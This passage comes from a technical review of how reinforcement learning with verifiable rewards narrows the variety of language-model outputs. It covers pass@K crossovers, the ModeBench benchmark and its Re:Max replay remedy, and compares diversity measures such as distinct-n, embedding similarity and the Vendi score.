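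Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a base model's existing solutions more likely but does not teach it new ones.

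They also tested two possible remedies. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap, so low entropy was only part of the cause. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if a language-model judge also rated its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model for every number of attempts K up to 1,024.

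Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They also found the crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing probably explains only some of the base models' advantage in mathematics.

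Another objection is that the earlier experiments covered too few kinds of problem and stopped training too soon. The developers of ProRL, a longer form of RLVR, argued this, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). But more training on the same problems can make the loss of diversity worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes through one set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

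Their explanation starts from the small number of attempts that training makes at each problem, typically eight. If one of the eight is correct, P is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers. When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost more problems than it gained, so pass@K can fall even when a model gains new abilities.

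In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) questioned whether the crossovers were real. Of nine publicly available trained models tested under the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. The length limit could determine whether a crossover appeared, because base models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often. On one set of 1,000 problems, the same pair of models showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, one without statistical support at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

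Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters began to fall behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Yang found no clear evidence that the two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind theirs.

The losses came from a small group of problems. Training improved average results on the hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of those the base model could solve, the trained model settled on one wrong answer. The base model solved two problems from the AIME competition equally often, 14 times in 128. After training with ProRL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Once a model has collapsed onto a wrong answer like this, more attempts do little to help. Models that Yang trained in separate runs with GRPO fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and were still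 behind at 4,096.

These results show that the original conclusion was too broad, though the effect is real in some models. A theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a crossover occurs if and only if training makes the model worse at the hardest problems the base model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accordingly recommends letting the model narrow its outputs on easy problems while preserving its entropy on borderline ones.

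None of this work shows how many different correct solutions a model still produces. Pass@K counts a problem as solved if at least one of K sampled answers is correct, so a model could get a perfect score while repeating the same solution to each problem every time.

### A checker that identifies the solution

The graph-colouring result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from ModeBench, a benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built to measure this kind of repetition. Its checker returns either "incorrect" or a label for the solution, and correct answers with the same label belong to the same mode. The labels come from running or checking the answer, so they don't depend on wording or on a second model's judgement. The benchmark covers five kinds of task.

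| Task | What the model must produce | Two answers are the same mode if | Average known modes, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the uncoloured points | Every point has the same colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A sum that uses given numbers to reach a target | They differ only in the order of terms added or multiplied | 4.5 |
| Python factors | A short function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | They return the same four factors | 229 |
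| MathIR | A sequence of algebra steps that solves for x | They pass through the same equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | They use the same ingredients | 18.2 |

In one Python problem, the numbers are 18, 82, 91 and 93. 18 has four factors other than 1 and itself, and each of the other numbers has two, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. A MathIR problem asks for x in x/2 − 9 = −1. The model can add 9 to both sides and then double them, or double first and then add 18. Both routes give x = 16, so a checker that compared only final answers would treat them as the same.

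Some of the distinctions between modes are slight. In Countdown, for example, (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) count as different modes, although few people would consider them different solutions.

d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety by *pairwise correct-mode diversity*, or PCMD. If q_c is the share of correct answers that fall in mode c, then

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c².

PCMD is the chance that two correct answers differ, which is one minus the collision probability among correct answers. It is 0 when every correct answer is the same and 1 − 1/m when m modes are equally common. The effective number of correct modes is 1/(1 − PCMD).

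A more familiar measure, distinct@K, is the expected number of different correct modes in K samples:

distinct@K = Σ [1 − (1 − P q_c)^K].

It depends on accuracy through P, so it can rise while variety falls. Suppose training makes a model much more accurate but concentrates its correct answers on one of four modes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is correct | 10% | 90% |
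| Shares of the four correct modes | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% |
| pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Effective number of correct modes | 4 | 1.06 |

The trained model produces more distinct correct answers in eight attempts only because the untrained one was usually wrong.

PCMD is defined only for problems where the model gives at least two correct answers, so training can change which problems enter the average.

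### What training did to the number of solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three algorithms. These were GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons between the trained and untrained model. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

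To test whether a changing set of problems was responsible, the researchers drew 64 answers per problem on graph colouring and PantryPlan. They compared PCMD only on problems the model had answered correctly at least twice both before and after training with Dr. GRPO. Diversity fell in all 30 runs, across three small models.

The most extreme result with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was again in Python. Before training, an average of 7.99 out of eight answers to the same problem were distinct, and many were wrong. After training with Dr. GRPO, all eight answers were identical for every problem in all five runs. Groups of identical answers produce no update, and only 1.5% of the training groups in these runs contained both correct and incorrect answers.

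More sampling during training did not prevent the collapse. The researchers gave Dr. GRPO 50% more samples, either by training for longer or by drawing larger groups. Averaged over the five tasks, PCMD was 0.004 with the standard budget, 0.013 with longer training and 0.008 with larger groups.

### Released models

The researchers also tested seven commercial and open models, collecting eight answers from each model to every problem at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average PCMD over the 13 combinations of task and level on which every model gave enough correct answers.

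| Model | PCMD | Effective number of correct modes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

All seven had fewer than 1.5 effective modes. On the hardest graph-colouring problems in this test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same colouring twice in 95.1% of pairs of correct answers. Choosing evenly among the valid colourings would have given a repeat in about 19% of pairs. Models released since these tests may give different results.

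The comparison cannot isolate RLVR as the cause, and the prompts also contributed. The MathIR prompts included guidance on the order of operations. When the researchers removed it, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.87 more modes in eight correct answers on the second and third levels.

Eight answers might simply be too few to reveal the other solutions. The researchers therefore drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 32 problems per task and level. This is the average number of different correct modes they found:

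| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53 | 2.63 | 1.72 | About 6 at Level 1 |
| MathIR | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 | At least 5 |
| Python factors | 3.75 | 1.44 | 1.34 | About 222 to 355 |

The curves had nearly flattened by 512 answers. Going from 256 to 512 added only 0.14 to 0.27 colourings per problem, and at most 0.07 Python modes on the two harder levels. The exception was PantryPlan, where the model found between 4.9 and 6.9 of about 16 or 17 sets of ingredients, and the last doubling still added 0.6 or 0.7.

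Raising the sampling temperature helped somewhat. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.67 different correct modes in eight answers at a temperature of 0 and 1.15 at a temperature of 2, while its accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. But raising Kimi K3's temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut its accuracy from 97% to 21%, because most answers ran until they reached the length limit.

Combining two models was safer. For all 21 pairs, four answers from each model contained more modes than the average for eight answers from just one of the two, though the gain was only 0.12 to 0.27 modes.

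### Rehearsing every solution equally

The remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, *Re:Max*, saves correct solutions so that the model can keep practising them after it stops producing them. It adds three steps to MaxRL:

1. When the model first finds a correct mode for a training problem, the program stores that answer. It keeps at most 16 modes per problem and one example of each.
2. At every update, the program picks one problem with stored answers, taking the problems in rotation.
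3. The update raises the probability of all the stored answers to that problem, giving each mode equal weight.

If B is the set of stored answers e_c for problem x, and |e_c| is the length of an answer in tokens, the added loss is

L = −(1/|B|) Σ ln π(e_c | x) / |e_c|.

In a simplified model with one logit per mode, this loss pushes the logit of each stored mode c in proportion to 1/k − π_c, where k is the number of stored modes and π_c is the model's probability of mode c. If the two stored modes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the pushes are −0.4 and +0.4. When a stored mode's probability is close to zero, it still receives a push of nearly 1/k, whereas on-policy training would barely reinforce it.

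The table shows the average change in scores when the researchers added replay to MaxRL.

| Model | Change in pass@8 | Change in PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.154 | +0.088 |

Replay improved accuracy as well as variety, probably because the stored successes gave the model something to learn from when its new answers were all wrong. An experiment with *Re:Dr*, which adds the same replay to Dr. GRPO, separated the effect of remembering one success from the effect of balancing several. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, average PCMD was 0.004 without replay, 0.218 when the program stored only the first correct mode for each problem, and 0.372 when it stored them all.

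The benefit depends partly on how modes are defined. On the second level of the Python task, Re:Dr produced 0.43 more distinct modes in eight answers than Dr. GRPO. When a factor and its partner, such as 2 and 9 for 18, counted as one mode, the gain shrank to 0.08.

Replay also needs a checker that can tell solutions apart. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where every derivation of the right answer has the same label, adding replay to MaxRL changed little. Replay did help Dr. GRPO, which on its own had lowered pass@32 on the AMC23 competition problems from 0.875 to 0.767. Dr. GRPO with replay (Re:Dr) scored 0.850, but MaxRL reached the same score without replay.

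A strong KL penalty is an alternative that needs no stored answers. The researchers added penalties of β = 0.001 to 0.3 to Dr. GRPO and compared the results with Re:Dr. At β = 0.3, the better method depended on the task:

| Task | Method | pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Re:Dr | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Re:Dr | 0.816 | 0.039 |

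On PantryPlan, the untrained model already had a PCMD of 0.91, and the KL penalty preserved that variety without reducing accuracy. On MathIR, the penalty kept the model too close to its starting point to learn the task. Replay's advantage on MathIR was in accuracy, since the model's solutions remained almost as concentrated as before. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety already in the reference model, while replay depends on training to find the solutions it keeps. On graph colouring, replay gave the better combination of accuracy and variety at every penalty tested.

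Most of this evidence comes from very small models. In a single run per task with Qwen2.5-7B, Re:Max was much more accurate than MaxRL on graph colouring and MathIR. On PantryPlan, the two were about equally accurate, and Re:Max's answers were slightly less varied.

### Theorem provers that open every proof the same way

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an older prover trained with reinforcement learning, on 244 theorems. It proved 38 with 16 attempts per theorem, 42 with 32 attempts, and still 42 with 64.

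A Lean proof is a series of commands called *tactics*. For 49% of the theorems, the prover began all 64 attempts with the same tactic, and the median number of different opening tactics per theorem was two. Burton then made the prover start from a fixed list of common tactics, with occasional hints. This raised the number of theorems proved with 16 attempts per theorem from 38 to 55. Rewording the instructions left the total at 38, and adding irrelevant comments lowered it to 25, so the gain came from the new openings and hints rather than from varying the prompt.

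The effect was different for provers with other training:

| Prover | Training | Ordinary sampling | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Reinforcement learning | 38 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Reinforcement learning | 126 | 127 |
| Goedel-Prover | Supervised fine-tuning | 90 | 85 |

Over three runs, the first prover proved an average of 12 more theorems with the list, while Goedel-Prover proved an average of 10 fewer. Burton suggests that reinforcement learning had made the first prover stop using useful openings, whereas Goedel-Prover was already trying a wide enough range.

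Another possibility is that the list helps weak provers and hinders strong ones. Burton acknowledges this, but the strongest prover gained one theorem while the middle one lost several, so Burton is wrong to say that the gains shrink steadily as the starting score rises. Three provers are too few to establish either explanation. Goedel-Prover also solved no more theorems with 32 attempts than with 16, so a plateau is not by itself a sign of reinforcement learning.

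The base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved no theorems, with or without the list. Burton concludes that reinforcement learning both created the ability to prove theorems and caused the collapse. The first conclusion follows if, as Burton says, the two versions differ only in that training. The second is harder to establish, because the base version produced no correct proofs to compare with the trained version's. The trained version does use a narrow range of openings, but the comparison cannot show that an earlier version used a wider one.

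### Whether the lost variety matters

Repetition does no harm to someone who needs one correct answer. Every valid MathIR route gives the same x, so a model that always adds before it doubles is as useful to that person as one that varies the order.

Alternatives become useful when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by removing an option from a problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checking whether any answer in a set of correct answers still worked. If every answer in a set of PantryPlan snacks contains almonds, the whole set fails when almonds run out. The researchers compared sets of four correct answers so that a more accurate model would not have an advantage from having more of them. They used only removals that ruled out at least one known solution and left at least one. The table shows how many percentage points more often a set survived when training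 included replay.

| Task | Replay added to Dr. GRPO | Replay added to MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Countdown | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Python factors | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| MathIR | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PantryPlan | 9.8 | 6.6 |

The gains were largest in graph colouring and negligible in MathIR, where replay had hardly increased variety. When the researchers removed two options at once, the models trained with replay still did better in most cases, but Re:Max did 4.9 points worse than MaxRL on Countdown. Replay changes other things about a model besides its variety, and those changes may explain some of the benefit.

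The test also favours models that keep alternatives in advance. A capable model that is told the almonds have run out can often work out a new snack, so stored alternatives matter most when the change is unknown beforehand or asking again is impractical. Some alternatives may not be worth keeping. The ModeBench checker confirms that a solution meets the stated constraints, but PantryPlan does not test whether anyone would want to eat the snack.

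## Which measures notice collapse and which miss it

On graph colouring and the other ModeBench tasks, a program could identify the mode of each answer, which made PCMD easy to compute. Chemists can use #Circles for molecules, and image researchers have perceptual distances. No such program exists for stories, advice or research ideas, so developers have to choose between word counts, embeddings, clustering and judge models, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same outputs.

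### Why scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal collapse

Most evaluations score each output separately and report the average. If s(y) is the score of output y, the average for a policy π is Σ π(y) s(y). At least one output must score at or above this average. Even with a perfect scorer, a policy that produced only that output would therefore do at least as well as the original, however varied the original was.

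The collision probability, Σ p_i², contains products of probabilities, so estimating it requires comparing at least two outputs for the same prompt. The spread of the scores doesn't help detect collapse when every correct answer earns 1, as in graph colouring.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title to mean any failure that leaves the measurements looking normal. In one of its examples, from Pandey's study of AI agents in production, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

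### Counting repeated phrases

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. *Distinct-n* pools the outputs for a prompt and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. The metaphors "time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word phrases in total, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. For "time is a river" and "years flow past us", distinct-2 is 1, the highest possible value, although both describe time as flowing water.

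*Self-BLEU* has the same weakness. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores a text by how many of its n-grams also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other outputs for the same prompt as the references and averages the scores, so a high value means repetition. It rates the river and thief metaphors as more repetitive than the two flowing-water metaphors, because only the first pair shares phrases.

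Both measures take little compute because they need no neural network, and they detect stock phrases and copied sentences well. But longer outputs score lower on distinct-n even when their ideas are just as varied, because common words recur as a text goes on.

*Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams*, or EAD, is meant to correct for this. It divides the number of different n-grams by the number that random draws would produce,

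V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N],

where N is the total number of n-grams and V the number of possible ones. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) sets V to the vocabulary size raised to the power n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3,000 words of output, random draws would give about 2,912 different words, so the adjustment changes distinct-1 by only 3%. For two-word phrases, V is 2.5 billion and the adjustment practically disappears. Real writing repeats words such as "the" far more often than random draws would, so much of the length effect remains.

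### Average embedding similarity

Embeddings can show that two texts have similar meanings even when they share no words. A developer runs each output through an embedding model and averages the cosine similarity of all pairs. For ten outputs, this takes ten runs of a small model and 45 quick comparisons. Many papers report one minus this average as semantic diversity.

The average is hard to interpret because, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, answers to the same prompt are similar even when their ideas differ. Suppose that pairs with different ideas average 0.70 and pairs with the same idea average 0.85. If C is the collision probability, the overall average is

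0.70 + 0.15 C.

A model that never repeats an idea scores 0.70, and one that always does scores 0.85. An average of 0.775 would mean that half the pairs repeat an idea, but working this out requires knowing both of those scores for that prompt.

Another weakness of average dissimilarity, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*, is that it barely changes when a model with many modes loses half of them. If a model has m equally common modes with nothing in common, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m. Going from four modes to two lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5, but going from a hundred to fifty lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

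### Grouping outputs by meaning

*Semantic clustering* sorts the outputs into groups and treats each group as a mode. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each output with all the earlier ones and groups those that the NoveltyBench classifier labels equivalent. It then divides the number of groups by the number of outputs. The grouping can take 45 comparisons for ten outputs and 4,950 for a hundred.

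The classifier's mistakes affect the count. The order of the outputs can also affect it, as it can when researchers count molecular modes one at a time.

The other approach is to run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings, but different algorithms can find very different numbers of groups. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three on the same 2,150 responses to a request for a metaphor involving time. One found 42 groups in its main setting, another found 5 and the third found 4. Most of the responses used a river, so one idea can dominate even when an algorithm finds 42 groups.

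### Language models as judges

A language model can label the main idea of each output or decide whether two outputs are the same. It can also follow a different rule for each task, which is how Jain and colleagues' judges came close to human annotators. Labelling takes one model call per output and comparing takes one per pair, so this is usually the most expensive option.

*Natural language inference* is an alternative that takes less compute, using a smaller model to classify whether two texts agree or contradict each other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used it alongside three other measures, but not on the programming tasks, because agreement and contradiction mean little for code.

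The instructions to a judge have to cover answers that contain several ideas or none. Schaeffer and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to label the metaphors for time in 750 responses from newer models, 132 of which offered a choice of metaphors. Counting every metaphor in every response gave an effective number (the exponential of the entropy) of 6.23, which reflects the variety a reader might see. Counting only the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor gave 1.86, which reflects what the models choose when they commit to an answer.

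Answers that the judge cannot label cause a similar problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for more original metaphors on twelve topics, the share of unclassifiable answers rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest prompts. This rise alone would reduce the most common idea's share of all answers, even if the models were no more original.

### The Vendi score

To calculate the effective number of different outputs among n samples, Friedman and Dieng start with a table K of similarities, in which K_ij is the similarity of outputs i and j and every output has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n. For a suitable similarity function, such as cosine similarity, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of mode shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

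VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

Suppose there are three outputs, the first two identical and the third completely different:

| K | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3 and 1/3, which are the shares of the two modes, and 0. Their entropy is 0.270 + 0.366 = 0.637 nats, and the Vendi score is e^0.637, or 1.89. Three identical outputs would score 1, and three completely different ones would score 3.

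*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers. At q = 2, the result is 1/Σ λ_i². In this example it is 1.8, which is the effective number of modes calculated from each mode's share of the sample.

Unlike average dissimilarity, the Vendi score doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated modes doubles. Finding the eigenvalues needed to compute the score for n outputs takes time proportional to n³, which is fast for a hundred outputs but slow for tens of thousands. If each output has an embedding of d numbers, a shortcut takes time proportional to d²n.

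The Vendi score is only as reliable as its similarity function. Suppose three outputs express three different ideas, but each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues measured. The eigenvalues are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 1.89, the same as for two copies and one unrelated output. A Vendi score computed from raw embeddings therefore does not count ideas, though it can still be useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

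The score also depends on sample size, since it can never exceed the number of outputs. If a model has a hundred equally common, unrelated modes, the q = 2 version gives about 9 with ten outputs, 50 with a hundred and 91 with a thousand. Friedman and Dieng also recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, because a model that produced ten different kinds of nonsense would score close to 10.

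### More varied wording, less varied meaning

GX-Chen and colleagues measured diversity in three ways in their open-ended test of MARA. N-gram diversity is EAD averaged over phrases of one to five words, and semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between embeddings. The third measure comes from the NoveltyBench classifier.

| Model | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of 10 |
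|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GRPO raised n-gram diversity by 0.084, reduced semantic diversity by 0.027 and left the number of distinct answers almost unchanged. The standard errors are about 0.015 for the n-gram figures and 0.009 for the semantic ones, so the rise is clear but the fall is less certain. A developer who measured only n-grams would conclude that GRPO had made the model more varied. The forward-KL version of MARA has the best result in two columns, but its semantic diversity is lower than the untrained model's.

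### Different code, the same kind of change

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger disagreement in automated research loops. In these loops, a language model proposes an edit to a program that trains another model, the program runs, and the loop keeps the edit if a validation score improves. The model that proposes edits is not retrained, but it sees a summary of the loop's history, so past successes can influence what it tries next.

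The researchers measured the 20 most recent accepted edits in two ways. *Surface diversity* is the average edit distance between the code changes, scaled by their length. *Mechanism entropy* is the entropy of the edits' distribution across nine types, such as changes to the architecture, the data or the optimiser.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed edits to a program for instruction tuning. Surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, but mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 nats at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300. The effective number of types therefore fell from 5.8 to 3.3.

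The logs from a second task, which trained a small language model from scratch, show how both results can be true. Early edits changed an optimiser setting, the normalisation method, the length of the training sequences and the dropout rate. Late in the run, the model making the edits raised the warm-up from 200 to 240 steps, adjusted the optimiser twice and then cut the warm-up to 220 steps. These later edits changed different lines of code, but all were small adjustments to the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule.

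Entropy also fell when He and colleagues classified the edits differently, by 0.42 nats with four broad types and by 0.79 with 17 narrow ones. It fell by 0.51 when three people labelled a sample of 300 edits. The choice of nine types therefore does not explain the narrowing.

Surface diversity also did not reflect an improvement. He and colleagues tested a remedy that favours rare types of edit, rejects near-copies of earlier ones and undoes changes that do poorly on a separate test. At round 300, mechanism entropy was 1.18 without the remedy and 1.71 with it, while surface diversity was 0.66 in both cases.

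The lost variety seems to have reduced how much of the improvement carried over to the separate tests. Across four tasks, only 44% of the improvement measured in the ordinary loop also appeared on those tests. Favouring rare types and rejecting near-copies raised the share to 71%, even without the step that undoes changes.

### Similar content in different forms

Similarity between models shows the reverse problem, in which embeddings hide differences that other measures pick up. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts, and compared them using 25 measures. They put all the measures on one scale:

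N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

N = (D_random − D_inter)/(D_random − D_intra), where D_inter is the average distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, D_intra is the average distance between answers from one model, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random across all prompts. When N is 1, answers from two models differ no more than answers from one model. For embeddings, D_random was 0.895, D_inter was 0.176 and D_intra was 0.101, so N = 0.719/0.794, or about 0.905.

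| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.805 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.101 |

The models make similar points in different words, and each has its own habits for starting and ending an answer. Embedding similarity largely misses these differences and makes the models look almost interchangeable.

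Qiu and colleagues also compared 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families for every year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between answers from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, so newer models repeat themselves more. Between models, embedding distance fell by 10.0%, while the distance from sentence-by-sentence matching rose by 9.6%, so whether different models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Model size and architecture also changed over those years, so the comparison can't show which change in training was responsible.

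### Counting clusters or weighing them

A cluster count and a Vendi score can both show an increase in diversity but differ greatly in how large an increase they show. In *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026) trained generators of molecules and proteins to explore designs unlike their original training data. They counted the clusters of valid designs and calculated the Vendi score of the valid samples.

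| Designs | Clusters before | Clusters after | Vendi score before | Vendi score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules | 36 | 144 | 255 | 303 |
| Therapeutic peptides | 44 | 358 | 13.5 | 58.9 |
| Protein sequences | 67 | 103 | 12.9 | 42.1 |

For drug-like molecules, the number of clusters quadrupled but the Vendi score rose by only 19%. For proteins, the number of clusters rose by 55% while the Vendi score more than tripled. A new cluster adds one to the count however small it is, but its effect on the Vendi score depends on how many samples it contains and how different they are from the rest. In the first row, the Vendi score is several times the cluster count because the two measures define similarity differently.

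### Checks against human judgement

The best way to choose between the measures is to compare them with people's opinions. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of responses with either similar or varied content. The workers had to vary their wording in both cases, so counting different words was not enough to tell the two kinds of set apart.

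Embeddings do well on tests of this kind. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that a measure based on sentence embeddings correlated at 0.80 with the human labels on one of Tevet and Berant's datasets. With the best cutoff, it separated low-diversity sets from high-diversity ones 90% of the time.

The results for embedding similarity are weaker on ordinary model outputs. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.54 for BLEU and 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching. The sentence method used the same embedding model, so part of the problem may be compressing a whole answer into one vector. Embedding similarity's correlation with the ratings of form was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. Those ratings depended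 more on visible features, such as whether both answers used lists.

With 90 pairs, these correlations could easily be off by 0.1, but the gap between 0.80 and 0.42 is too large to dismiss. The second test is harder because it requires fine distinctions between single pairs, while the first only requires telling a varied set from a repetitive one. Embedding similarity may be good enough to detect severe repetition but too crude to rank models that are similarly diverse.

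The quality of the outputs can bias human ratings of diversity. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. One training method did relatively worse in the human ratings than in the automated ones. The paper suggests that people may hesitate to call a set of bad stories diverse. A learned measure of diversity matched the human ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did.

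Automated measures can also be inaccurate when the outputs are poor. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures of content stayed accurate for both good and bad outputs, while measures of form, such as self-BLEU, were less consistent.

### The embedding model, the threshold and text length

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items whose diversity ranking they already knew. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the topics were. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. The Vendi score's correlation averaged 0.77 on the Wikipedia tests. The best measure, which builds a network from the embeddings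 and calculates its entropy, averaged 0.88.

Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance. However, their collections cover many topics, and the ranking could differ for ten answers to one prompt.

Some of the results depended on the embedding model. With MiniLM, a small model, average distance detected neither the number of topics nor how evenly the sentences were spread very well. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it detected both reasonably well, and with E5, it detected only evenness well. A model trained to recognise writing style was no use for measuring diversity of meaning.

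A large enough change can show up under different measurement choices. In the instruction-tuning loop, the number of semantic clusters fell by 68% under the main settings. When He and colleagues changed the embedding model, the clustering method or the model that summarised the edits, it fell by 62% to 71%.

Similarity thresholds need more care. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 54% of the answer pairs a language model had labelled as different ideas had a similarity above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would count most of these pairs as repeats. A very high threshold can miss near-copies. When He and colleagues raised the cutoff for rejecting near-copies from 0.85 to 0.95, the loop rejected almost nothing, and the loss of clusters rose from 21% to 55%.

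Text length affects embedding measures less than it affects distinct-n. The work that supplied Qiu and colleagues' answers included a human study of 500 pairs, in which similarity in length had a correlation of only 0.08 with embedding similarity. Length can still confound a comparison when a new prompt also makes the answers longer. The prompts for original metaphors changed the median length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times its previous value. Schaeffer and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation for the extra diversity because the prompt that increased diversity most produced the shortest answers.

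## How to test a model for collapse

A test for collapse needs repeated outputs for the same prompt, a rule for grouping them and something to compare the result with. The same procedure works for text, images and molecules:

1. Write down when two outputs count as the same, before looking at any of them.
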